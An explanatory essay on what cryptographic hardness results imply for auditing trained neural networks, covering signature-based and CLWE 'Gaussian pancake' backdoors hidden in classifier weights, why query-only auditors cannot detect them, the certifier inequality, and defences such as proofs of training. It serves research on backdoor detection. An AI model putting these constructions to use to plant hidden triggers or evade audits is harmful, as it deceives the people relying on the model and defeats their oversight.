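# What cryptographic hardness results imply for verifying trained neural networks

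## What an auditor must establish, and the cryptography needed to judge it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on example data. Many people who rely on a network did not train it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside firm. The classifier takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and outputs "approve" or "refuse". The firm could build it so that a tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the requested amount, always produces an approval, and could then sell applicants instructions for making that change. A mechanism planted in this way is called a backdoor, and the input or change that activates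 it is its trigger. The auditor, either the bank or someone it hires, has to decide whether to trust the classifier. Cryptography matters to the auditor because a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor using the same mathematics that is used to encrypt messages.

The bank might want any of three guarantees. The first is that the classifier errs on at most, say, 2% of applications like those the bank normally receives. The second is that no possible application makes the classifier misbehave, where the bank has to define misbehavior (for instance, changing a few digits turns a refusal into an approval). The third is that the firm got these weights by running the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, with honestly drawn random numbers. A classifier can meet one of these guarantees without meeting the others. Honest training makes mistakes, so a classifier that was trained as agreed and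 is 98% accurate can still treat some applications absurdly. Another classifier with the same accuracy could have a faked training history and yet be harmless.

Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, use an aircraft's terrain warning to distinguish universal claims from average ones. Once testers have found a combination of altitude and descent rate at which the warning sounds too late, they know it has a fault, but the certification authority still needs to know how often the fleet meets those conditions. Verifying a program means showing that no input makes it fail, while estimating its reliability means measuring the probability that it fails in use. For an aircraft, that probability is often what matters, because flight conditions aren't chosen to make the warning fail. A bank facing loan fraud needs the stronger guarantee that no failing input exists, because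 a fraudster will look for one.

What the auditor can establish also depends on the access the firm gives. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit applications and see decisions. White-box access adds the full description of the classifier, including its weights. The firm may also share its training code, data, documentation and the results of its own tests, which Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call "outside-the-box" access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that queries alone are unreliable for finding backdoors because the auditor has to guess which inputs to try. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, Google claimed that input/output testing would always be a better check than access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and the arithmetic below supports them in the case of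 backdoors.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most outside assessments of leading AI companies still rely on public information and public products. They propose four levels of assurance with steadily deeper access. At the highest level, auditors could rule out material deception by the developer, which is the assurance needed against a planted backdoor, but they regard the upper two levels as not yet feasible.

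### What testing can settle

Average accuracy is relatively easy to guarantee. The auditor draws n applications at random from the population the bank serves and runs the classifier on each. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of n clean results would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n clean tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. More generally, the bound is about ln(1/δ)/n at confidence 1 − δ. Rare failures take many tests to rule out. A failure that affects one input in ten thousand may take many thousands of runs to appear, as Ray and Thakkar note, and by the 3/n rule, certifying a failure rate below one in a billion takes three billion clean runs.

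Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, restates this as a question of how far a clean result should change anyone's beliefs. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, a clean run multiplies the odds that a model does harm once in a thousand prompts, rather than once in two thousand, by 0.77. That barely changes them, and the factor approaches 1 as the harm gets rarer. Kaur works at a security vendor's research lab, but the derivation is short enough to check by hand.

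The 3/n rule also assumes that the auditor fixed n in advance. In practice, testers watch the results and stop when the results look good enough, which invalidates the guarantee. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next run shows a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, and this bound stays valid whenever the tester chooses to stop. It can also handle test inputs that follow a different distribution from the inputs in use, provided the tester knows how the two distributions differ.

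Random tests like these are almost certain to miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Suppose the trigger is one particular setting of 128 bits scattered through the low-order digits of an application, and that in ordinary applications those bits vary like coin flips. A random test then hits the trigger with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, about 3 in 10³⁹. After a million clean tests, an auditor can correctly put the failure rate below roughly 3 in a million, but some 10³³ triggers of this size could exist within that bound. In Kaur's terms, the clean result multiplies the odds that the trigger exists by a number that differs from 1 only in the 33rd decimal place. At a billion tests a second, running as many tests as there are settings would take about 10²² years.

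Choosing queries more cleverly does not help either, because each query that returns a normal-looking answer eliminates only one of the 2¹²⁸ settings. The bound is correct for applications drawn at random, but the customer who bought the trigger does not draw one at random, and the failure rate for that customer is 1.

So the auditor asks for the weights. If the firm had stored the 128-bit pattern in the network and compared inputs against it, a careful reader could find the comparison and copy the pattern. But if certain computational problems are hard, a firm can hand over the complete program and still keep the trigger secret, so white-box access doesn't guarantee that the auditor will find it.

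### Hardness, with the auditor as codebreaker

Cryptographers design tasks that are easy for anyone who holds a secret and infeasible for everyone else. Usually the secret protects an honest party from a codebreaker. Here a dishonest trainer holds the secret and the auditor is in the codebreaker's position, so the theorems that limit codebreakers also limit the auditor.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size n. Solving n linear equations in n unknowns by elimination takes around n³ steps, or about two million for n = 128. Trying every n-bit key takes 2ⁿ steps, which is infeasible for n = 128. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, explains that by convention honest users are limited to a small, fixed polynomial number of steps, while the adversary may use any polynomial number. An impossibility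 result in this style therefore covers auditors who have far more computing power than the trainer had. But the result is stated for all sufficiently large n, so by itself it gives no figure for a network of a particular size.

Even a blind guess sometimes succeeds, so the definitions allow a small advantage over guessing. The advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse power of n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n² is not, because an event with probability 1/n² will probably occur within a few times n² tries, which a polynomial-time auditor has time to make.

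These two notions let us define precisely when a tampered object looks like an untampered one. Distributions X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if, for every polynomial-time algorithm D that outputs 0 or 1, the difference |Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]| is negligible. The standard example is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a long one, say 128 bits into a million. It has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs, a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings, so anyone with unlimited time could list them and check whether a given string is among them. But if the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its output from a random string with more than negligible advantage. Goldreich also describes why more samples do not help the auditor. When both distributions can be sampled efficiently, indistinguishability for one sample implies indistinguishability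 for polynomially many independent samples.

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, regardless of how much computing power it takes to detect that gap. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time is at distance 0.01 from a fair coin. The generator's output is at distance almost 1 from a truly random string, even though no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. When the distance is some small ε, the two distributions are statistically close, and no algorithm, however long it runs, can tell them apart from a single sample with an advantage greater than ε. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this limits how much tampering can lower the score on an ordinary quality check: if honest training yields 99% accuracy, a tampered procedure within distance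 ε of it yields at least 99% − ε.

### The tools a dishonest trainer can use

The basic ingredient is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The usual candidate is multiplying two primes. It is easy to compute 101 × 113 = 11,413, and still easy to recover the two primes from a number this small. But when the primes have hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to recover them on an ordinary computer.

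One can build digital signatures from any one-way function. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Suppose a customer signs "pay Ann 100" and the bank checks the signature with the public key. If a thief changes the message to "pay Ann 900", the check fails. The thief cannot produce a valid signature on a new message even after seeing many signatures on other messages. Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to neural networks. A network can contain the signature check in plain view and treat any input that passes it as a trigger. An auditor can read every weight and recognise the check, yet still be unable to produce an input that passes it.

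Other cryptographic tools can help the auditor. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. Suppose Ann and Ben want to toss a coin by telephone. Ann picks heads or tails, appends a long random string, feeds both through a public hash function (a scrambling function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output) and reads out the short result. Ben makes his guess, and then Ann reveals her choice and the random string. The hash keeps Ben from learning her choice before he guesses and keeps Ann from changing it afterwards. A firm can likewise commit to its training data or its weights. It can then prove things about them without revealing them by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes related techniques for proving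 that a stated computation was carried out correctly. Checking such a proof typically takes much less computation than redoing the work.

Much of what follows rests on one further problem, learning with errors (LWE), which is to find a list of secret numbers from linear equations that are each slightly wrong. Wallden's lecture slides, *Post-Quantum Cryptography II*, give an example with four unknowns in which arithmetic wraps around at 17. The first two equations are 14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8 and 13s₁ + 14s₂ + 14s₃ + 6s₄ ≈ 16. The secret (0, 13, 9, 11) fits both. The left side of the first is 262, which leaves remainder 7 on division by 17, one less than 8. The left side of the second is 374, which leaves remainder 0, one away from 16 because the number after 16 wraps around to 0. A computer can quickly try all 83,521 candidates in this example, but trying every candidate is infeasible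 with hundreds of unknowns.

Without the errors, elimination would solve the system immediately. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2024), a revision of the 2005 work that introduced LWE, explains how small errors make elimination fail. In the simplest case, every number is 0 or 1. Elimination isolates an unknown by adding many equations together, which also combines their errors. If each equation is right 90% of the time, the sum of 50 of them is right about 50.0007% of the time. The auditor would need billions of repetitions to detect that bias, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the system.

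Regev also proves that even distinguishing such noisy equations from equations with random right-hand sides is as hard as finding the secret. This makes them well suited to hiding a structure in numbers that are supposed to be random, such as a network's initial weights.

### Hard on average, and hard only if

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances. It is hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on almost all instances drawn from a stated distribution. For example, half of all whole numbers are even, so finding a factor of a random number is often trivial, but factoring the product of two large random primes seems to be infeasible nearly every time. If a problem is hard only in the worst case, an auditor may still succeed, because the network being audited may be an easy instance. Average-case hardness makes success very unlikely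 if the trainer draws the network from the hard distribution, as a dishonest trainer will. Goldreich includes average-case hardness in the definition of a one-way function, which must be hard to invert on typical inputs, not just on a few.

Average-case hardness is a strong assumption, but Regev's main theorem derives it for LWE from a worst-case assumption. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a basic problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points from an awkward description of the grid. Regev shows that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would yield an efficient quantum algorithm that approximates this distance for every lattice, including the hardest ones. The need for a quantum computer weakens the argument. Chris Peikert later removed it, but his proof requires either an enormous modulus or a less standard assumption. It is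 also a conjecture that quantum computers cannot solve these lattice problems. Regev guesses that it is true, but the only evidence he cites is that no known quantum algorithm outperforms the classical ones.

Regev's theorem is proved by reduction, as is almost every result in this area. To show that a task is hard, one shows how to convert any program for it into a program for a problem that people already believe to be hard. For example, suppose someone has a program that finds square roots modulo a product of two unknown primes, such as 77. To factor 77, they can pick a number, say 10, and square it to get 100, which leaves remainder 23 on division by 77. They then run the program to find a square root of 23. Because 23 has several square roots and the program isn't given the one that was squared, half the time it will return a root other than ±10, such as 45. Then 45 − 10 = 35, and the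 greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, which is a prime factor of 77. An efficient square-root program could therefore be used to factor efficiently, so if factoring is hard, no such program exists. The theorems about hidden backdoors have the same form, with an auditor's detector in place of the square-root program and a lattice problem in place of factoring. They show that an auditor who could reliably tell backdoored networks from honestly trained ones could also break cryptography based on the lattice problem.

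Everything proved this way is conditional. P is the class of problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions they can check in polynomial time. If P = NP, anything quick to check is quick to find. An auditor could then efficiently forge signatures, recover LWE secrets and find the input that passes a check written into a network's weights, and no one-way function would exist. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. Goldreich notes that even such a proof would not be enough, because it would establish only worst-case hardness, whereas cryptography needs problems that are hard on average. The justification he can offer for assuming that one-way functions exist is the shared belief of hundreds or thousands of researchers.

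An accurate statement of an impossibility result has the form "if this problem is hard, no polynomial-time auditor can do that". Some results assume only that one-way functions exist, while others assume that specific lattice problems are hard. Confidence in any of these assumptions can change as attacks improve.

Two of the facts above would hold even if P = NP. First, an auditor restricted to queries would still face the 2¹²⁸ barrier, because it comes from counting guesses, and faster computation does not reduce the number of guesses. Second, the tampered networks of Bogdanov and colleagues would still be so close statistically to honest ones that no algorithm of any speed could reliably tell them apart. Their backdoor gives the trainer pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. The construction needs a hardness assumption only to prevent others from finding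 such pairs, which also exist in honestly trained networks.

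## Why an undetectable backdoor rules out a reliable certifier

An auditor could reject a model without knowing a trigger, by recognising from its weights or answers that it has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues defined what a dishonest trainer must achieve to prevent even this, and later work has largely adopted their definition.

It involves three algorithms. Train, the procedure the bank and the firm agreed on, draws labelled examples and random numbers and returns a classifier h, which answers +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). Backdoor, which a dishonest firm runs instead, returns a classifier h̃ and a secret backdoor key. Activate takes the key and an application x and returns an altered application x′ that is within a fixed distance γ of x and gets the opposite decision, so h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). All three run in polynomial time.

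Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if the classifiers Backdoor produces are computationally indistinguishable from those Train produces, whatever the data distribution. Black-box undetectability requires this only against algorithms that can query the classifier but not inspect it, while white-box undetectability requires it against algorithms that have the classifier's full description. In both cases the backdoored classifier must be about as accurate as an honest one, or an auditor could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. Triggers must therefore be very rare among ordinary applications.

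The definition makes a backdoor undetectable only relative to a training procedure, Train. A network with a visible signature check stands out from the outputs of ordinary training, but it would look normal if Train put such a check into every model, say to enforce software licences. We therefore cannot say whether a model could contain an undetectable backdoor without first specifying Train.

### A signature check inside a classifier

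The first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. The firm trains h honestly and generates a secret signing key and the matching public key. It then splits each application into three parts: w, which holds nearly everything the applicant wrote; a single bit y; and a string σ as long as a signature. The altered classifier h̃ checks whether σ is a valid signature on w and y together. If it is, h̃ approves when y = 0 and refuses when y = 1, regardless of the application's merits. Otherwise, h̃ returns h's output.

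To use the backdoor, the firm picks the y it wants, signs w and y with the secret key, and writes the signature over σ. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the application. Each customer needs a separate signature because it depends on that customer's w.

Suppose an efficient auditor could tell h̃ from h by submitting queries. The two classifiers give identical answers to every application without a valid signature, so the auditor must submit at least one application that has one. Anyone could then forge a signature by building h̃ from h and the public key, running the auditor on it, checking each query with the public key, and keeping the first one that passes. That query would contain a valid signature made without the secret key, which the security of the signature scheme makes infeasible.

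The argument holds however the auditor chooses queries, so it covers red-teaming, benchmarks and searches that adapt to earlier answers. It also holds if the auditor can query both the original h and the altered h̃. Nobody without the key can find an input on which the two differ, so their measured accuracy is the same on any test set, except with a probability about as small as that of guessing a signature.

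An auditor who reads the weights still can't find a trigger, but can see the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it, and they acknowledge that someone who inspects the model may work out that it has a backdoor. A loan classifier has no use for signature verification, so an auditor who recognises the check can reject the model or remove the check without having to trigger a wrong decision. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the verification step of some lattice-based signatures fits in a network four layers deep, so adding it to a deeper network doesn't increase that network's depth. They expect the result to look more like a naturally trained network, but they have no proof that it would escape detection.

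The construction also requires an input longer than the security parameter, the number that fixes how hard forgery is. Goldwasser and colleagues mention this requirement, but their bank example obscures how much it matters. A 512-bit signature takes about 154 decimal digits, far more than the last digits of a loan amount can hold. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 150,528 colour values, and the lowest bit of each could carry part of a signature without visibly changing the picture. But if an applicant can alter only 20 bits without anyone noticing, each application has about a million possible alterations, and an auditor can try them all on as many sample applications as time allows. A bank with a short, rigid application form is therefore safer from this particular backdoor than a bank that feeds scanned documents to its classifier.

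### What leaked triggers reveal

If the firm sells its service widely, the bank may eventually get hold of some fraudulent applications. How much it can learn from them depends on the backdoor's design. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes the crudest version, in which the model checks the least significant bits of the input for a fixed password. Anyone who learns the password can activate the backdoor on any application.

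Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing its triggers does not help an attacker make new ones. The formal definition compares two attackers who each try to produce a pair of nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. One receives only the model, while the other can also request triggers for polynomially many inputs of its choice. The attacker with triggers may not return a pair it was given. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker with triggers, some attacker without them succeeds almost as often. The definition has to be comparative because ordinary classifiers already have many such pairs, known as adversarial examples, and an attacker may be able to find some without seeing any triggers.

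The signature backdoor meets this definition even though both attackers can read the public key in the model. The attacker without triggers generates a new key pair, puts its own public key in its copy of the model, and signs all the triggers that the other attacker would have requested. It then runs the other attacker's method on this copy. If the method's output relied on a new valid signature, the method would be forging signatures. So the output must exploit some ordinary weakness of h that is also present in the model the firm delivered. If the bank recovers fifty triggers, it can therefore block those fifty applications, but it can't use the triggers to construct another one.

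The bank might settle for recognising triggers as they arrive. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this is feasible when an attacker installs the backdoor only through the labels of training examples. The training procedure then learns from labelled examples which inputs are triggers, so a defender who collects as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get a recogniser about as accurate as the backdoor. But the defender needs those examples first, so the result gives no way to detect a backdoor whose triggers have never surfaced. It also doesn't cover backdoors installed by other routes. A firm that trains the model itself could write to the weights directly or choose the random numbers, as the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues do.

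### The certifier inequality

Consider any efficient certifier. Let c be the probability that it accepts a model from Train, and s the probability that it accepts a model from Backdoor. The bank wants c close to 1 and s equal to 0. But a certifier that outputs 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject" is also an algorithm for telling the two kinds of model apart, and its advantage is |c − s|. If no efficient algorithm has an advantage greater than ε, then

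c − s ≤ ε.

This line completes the proof. Suppose ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. An efficient certifier that accepts 95% of honest models then also accepts 95% of backdoored ones, to within about one in a trillion. One that never accepts a backdoored model has s = 0, so it accepts at most about one honest model in a trillion. A certifier that tosses a coin accepts half of each kind (c = s = 0.5), and no efficient certifier separates the two kinds noticeably better.

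Suppose the bank thinks that one firm in ten would plant such a backdoor, and the certifier accepts the model. If the certifier accepts clean models with probability c and backdoored models with probability s, then by Bayes' rule the probability of a backdoor is now 0.1s / (0.1s + 0.9c). When c and s are equal, this is still 0.1, so the bank has learned nothing about the backdoor from the audit it paid for.

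A certifier that rejects many good objects can still be useful if it never accepts a bad one. *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (2020) makes this point about random matrices, where one can keep drawing new matrices until the certifier accepts one. An honest firm could likewise retrain with new random numbers until a model passes. If an honestly trained model passes with probability c, this takes 1/c training runs on average, which is three if c is one third and about a trillion if c is 2⁻⁴⁰.

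The value of ε depends on the construction. In the statistically hidden backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, the first layer condenses n input numbers into m, and the advantage is of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. If m/n is one in ten thousand, ε is about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. A certifier that never accepts their tampered models could then accept at most about 1% of honest ones. This limit is much looser than one in a trillion, but it applies even to certifiers with unlimited computing time.

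Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, reach the same kind of bound from statistics. If half of all models have backdoors, a certifier errs with probability ½(1 − c) + ½s = ½ − ½(c − s), which is 49.5% when c − s is 0.01. In their setting, an attacker replaces some of the training examples and training proceeds normally. They prove that if examples can take infinitely many values, for every detector there is a clean data distribution and a backdoor for which the detector does no better than guessing, even when it is given the clean distribution and the training set.

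That theorem needs no cryptographic assumption, but it lets the attacker choose the backdoor to suit the detector. An undetectable backdoor, as Goldwasser and colleagues define it, is a stronger threat because one fixed Backdoor procedure defeats every efficient detector, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Judging a detection tool by this inequality requires estimates of both s and c. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all published defences report results only on backdoored models and omit the rate of false alarms on clean ones. Such an evaluation estimates s but not c, so a tool that rejects every model would get a perfect score.

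### When a certifier does exist

The inequality also works in the other direction. Suppose an efficient certifier accepts only models with a property the bank cares about, and accepts honest models with probability c. If a backdoor makes models violate that property, the certifier never accepts them, so s = 0 and the certifier distinguishes backdoored models from honest ones with advantage c. Therefore, unless c is negligible, the honest training procedure has no undetectable backdoor that violates the certified property.

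A simple classifier illustrates this. Suppose an application has five fields, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the classifier's score is a weighted sum of them. The bank wants the score to change by no more than 0.01 if no field changes by more than 0.01. This holds whenever the sizes of the five weights add up to at most 1. If Train always respects that limit, a certifier only has to check that the model is a weighted sum and that its weights are within the limit, and it will accept every honest model. A backdoor that moves the score from −0.4 to +0.4 through edits of 0.01 per field would need weights whose sizes add up to at least 80, so the certifier would reject it.

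The guarantee covers only the certified property. The firm could still give the applicant's address more weight than the data justify, and the certifier would accept the model as long as the total stayed within 1. The networks of Bogdanov and colleagues have a similar gap. Every layer after the first obeys limits on how much it can stretch or shrink differences between its inputs. Other researchers enforce these limits to make networks more robust. The backdoor can stay within them because it makes the first layer produce almost the same output for two distant inputs. The auditor couldn't instead certify that no such pairs exist, because honest networks of this kind contain them too, and a certifier that never issues a false certificate would have to reject those networks as well.

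In other cases, honest objects do have the property, and the only difficulty is certifying it. Wang, Berthet and Plan (2016), in *Average-case hardness of RIP certification*, study an example from signal processing, where engineers want matrices that nearly preserve the length of every vector with at most k non-zero entries. They require a certifier never to accept a matrix that lacks this property and to accept at least two thirds of random matrices. Almost all random matrices have the property once the number of rows exceeds a threshold roughly proportional to k. The efficient certifier they describe, which checks how strongly the columns overlap, needs a number of rows roughly proportional to k², which for k = 100 is on the order of a hundred times as many.

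Wang and colleagues prove that no efficient certifier covers the range in between, assuming that it is hard to detect an unusually dense cluster hidden in a random graph. Their proof converts a graph into a matrix. A purely random graph becomes a random matrix, which the certifier usually accepts, while a graph with a hidden cluster becomes a matrix that violates the property, which the certifier must reject. An efficient certifier would therefore detect the cluster, contradicting the assumption. The same inequality applies here, with the hidden cluster in place of a backdoor. Above the k² threshold, certification is feasible and detects any planted violation. Feasibility therefore depends on how an honest matrix is defined, in this case by its number of rows.

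### Testing the claim about robust learning

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that their backdoor constructions rule out efficient robustness certification, both for existing methods and for "any conceivable robust learning algorithm that may be developed in the future". They consider a training algorithm whose classifiers have no adversarial examples. If that algorithm has an undetectable backdoor, there are classifiers that look just like its output but have an adversarial example near every input. An efficient procedure that correctly certified robustness would tell the two apart, which contradicts undetectability.

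The conclusion holds for certifiers that only submit queries. The signature construction works for every Train, including a perfectly robust one, so no such certifier can reliably separate robust models from their backdoored copies. This assumes that the bank demands robustness within a distance large enough to include the changes a signature makes.

For certifiers that read the weights, the argument holds only if a white-box undetectable backdoor exists for the training algorithm. The signature construction doesn't supply one, because its check is visible. The five-weight classifier is a modest counterexample to the unconditional claim. Its training procedure is a conceivable learning algorithm, the resulting models resist small edits, and a certifier can confirm this by adding five numbers. A defender of the claim could reply that nobody would pay a firm to train so simple a model, and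 that more useful networks may be harder to certify. That may be true, but it has to be shown separately for each training procedure.

The white-box backdoors known so far cover only particular training procedures. Goldwasser and colleagues hid theirs in the random weights of networks with one hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that their framework depends on the weights coming from a known random distribution, so the auditor knows what an honest model looks like. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Goldwasser and colleagues' work left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for general models. Kalavasis and colleagues think backdoors that are both white-box undetectable and non-replicable are unlikely to exist for arbitrary training procedures, and they obtain such backdoors only when honest training ends by obfuscating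 the model. The five-weight classifier shows why the procedure must be restricted in some way.

The best-known white-box example is also weak evidence about robustness. Bogdanov and colleagues report, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that an efficient algorithm without the key can find better adversarial examples for the backdoored cosine networks of 2022 than the key provides. The algorithm must succeed about equally often on honest networks of the same kind, since otherwise it could be used to distinguish them from the backdoored ones. So the honest networks aren't robust at the distance of those examples either, and a certifier would be right to reject them. The construction proves that tampering can be invisible in the weights, but it doesn't show that training can produce robust models whose robustness nobody can certify.

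Goldwasser and colleagues also state that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is true for auditors who can only query the model. For auditors who can also see the weights, it is true for training procedures that have a proven white-box backdoor construction, and open or false for others.

### Ways around the inequality

The inequality applies to a certifier that sees only the finished model, compares it with the output of a given Train, and makes a claim about the model exactly as delivered. It no longer applies if an auditor changes any of these conditions.

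The bank can insist on a different training procedure, one whose honest models an efficient certifier accepts. The limit on the five weights did this, though such restrictions usually reduce what the model can compute. The bank can also fix every random number in advance. If it also holds the training data, exactly one model is honest, and the auditor can rerun Train and compare the results. Since Train runs in polynomial time, no white-box undetectable backdoor can exist for such a procedure. However, a bank with the resources to rerun the training might not have hired the firm.

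The bank can also demand evidence of how the firm produced the model, such as a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed training procedure. The auditor then checks the proof as well as the model, so a dishonest firm that could make its model look honest may still be unable to produce the proof. Goldwasser and colleagues say the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because their white-box constructions tamper only with those numbers and otherwise follow the procedure faithfully. The bank could supply the numbers itself, the firm could prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly by a coin-tossing protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest. By their account, producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training does. The bank and the firm must also have agreed on a procedure for the proof to refer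 to, which they haven't done if the bank hires the firm for its expertise and leaves the choice of procedure to it.

Finally, the bank can change how it uses the model, for instance by adding random noise to each application and averaging the decisions. The auditor can then certify the combined system without determining whether the model has a backdoor. If the bank rounds every requested amount to the nearest thousand before the classifier sees it, no signal in the lower digits can get through, although a firm that expects the rounding will put its signal in another field.

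## Backdoors hidden in random weights

An auditor who reads the weights can spot a signature check because ordinary training never produces one. A backdoor is harder to spot in the many random numbers that most training procedures draw at the start, because nobody expects those numbers to contain a pattern.

In a random-feature model, the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and never changes them, so those random numbers stay in the finished network. This layer turns an application x into m numbers φ₁(x), …, φₘ(x), called features, and training only sets the weights w₁, …, wₘ for the final sum. The classifier approves the application if w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x) is positive. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed this approach in 2007 and showed that, with enough cosine features, it performs as well as a more computationally intensive method based on the Gaussian kernel, a standard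 measure of similarity between data points.

An auditor of a model with a random first layer knows how an honest firm would distribute that layer's weights, but a dishonest firm knows this too and only has to imitate that distribution to avoid detection.

### Flipping every cosine at once

In the cosine version, feature i is cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)). Here gᵢ is a list of independent weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, gᵢ·x is the sum of each weight times its input, and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Adding a whole number to gᵢ·x + bᵢ leaves the feature unchanged, and adding a half-integer such as ½, 1½ or 7½ flips its sign.

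In the white-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the firm picks a secret list of numbers s, the backdoor key, and draws every gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is very close to a half-integer. To reverse a decision, it adds s to the application. Suppose a model has two features with gᵢ·x + bᵢ equal to 0.10 and 0.70. Their cosines are 0.809 and −0.309, so with output weights 2 and 1 the score is 1.309 and the classifier approves. If adding s shifts these values by 7.5 and −2.5, the cosines become −0.809 and 0.309, and the score becomes −1.309. Because every shift is close to a half-integer, adding s nearly negates every feature, and therefore the score, whatever the output weights are. The firm can therefore train the final layer honestly, even with a method designed to make it robust. The backdoor can fail only on applications whose score is already almost zero, because the shifts are not exactly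 half-integers.

The firm still needs weights that have this property and look like ordinary normal draws. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version of learning with errors that uses real numbers (CLWE). Each sample is a list y of d standard normal numbers together with a number z between 0 and 1. In the structured case, z is the fractional part of γ(y·u) + e, where u is a secret direction, γ is a scaling factor and e is a tiny random error. In the unstructured case, z is random and unrelated to y. The problem is to tell the two cases apart. If the firm keeps only the structured samples whose z is close to ½, then y·(γu) is close to a half-integer, so it can use these y as the weights and γu as the key.

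The proof needs γ to be at least 2√d, which is also the length of the key (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). To limit how many inputs the key changes, Goldwasser and colleagues put the structure in a random subset of the coordinates and draw the others from an ordinary normal distribution. With a million inputs, the key could occupy 1,000 of them and have length 2√1000, about 63. Someone who knew the key could measure the weights along its direction and see that they lie in thin slices about 1/63 apart, which is why researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In an unrelated direction, the weights form a smooth bell curve. Even along the key's direction, their mean and variance are almost exactly those of weights without a backdoor, so checking for a direction with unusual variance does not reveal it.

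Suppose an auditor had an efficient detector. Anyone given m lists of numbers, all drawn from either the honest distribution or the pancake distribution, could use them as the first layer, train a final layer on any data, and run the detector on the resulting network to learn which distribution the lists came from. Bruna and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm for telling the two apart would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in every lattice. They note that their result can also be read as a new route for quantum attacks on lattices. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) removes the need for a quantum computer by reducing ordinary LWE to the continuous version.

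A wide network gives the auditor more samples, since every feature supplies another list of weights. Extra samples eventually make some statistical problems efficiently solvable, but *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) explains that Gaussian pancakes remain hard for any number of samples that an efficient algorithm could read. Giving the auditor the random numbers doesn't help either, because they are the first-layer weights, which the auditor already has.

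### What the cosine key is worth

The key s doesn't stay secret for long once the backdoor is used, because every trigger is an application plus the same s. A bank that obtains one altered application and its original can subtract them to recover s. It can then activate the backdoor itself, or prove the fraud by computing gᵢ·s for every feature. In the tampered model, nearly all of these values fall within 0.01 of a half-integer, compared with about 2% in an honest model.

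A more serious weakness, which Christ and Gunn pointed out, is that an outsider without the key can do better than the key holder. Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder and an efficient outsider can do, and by that measure the cosine backdoor has strength below one.

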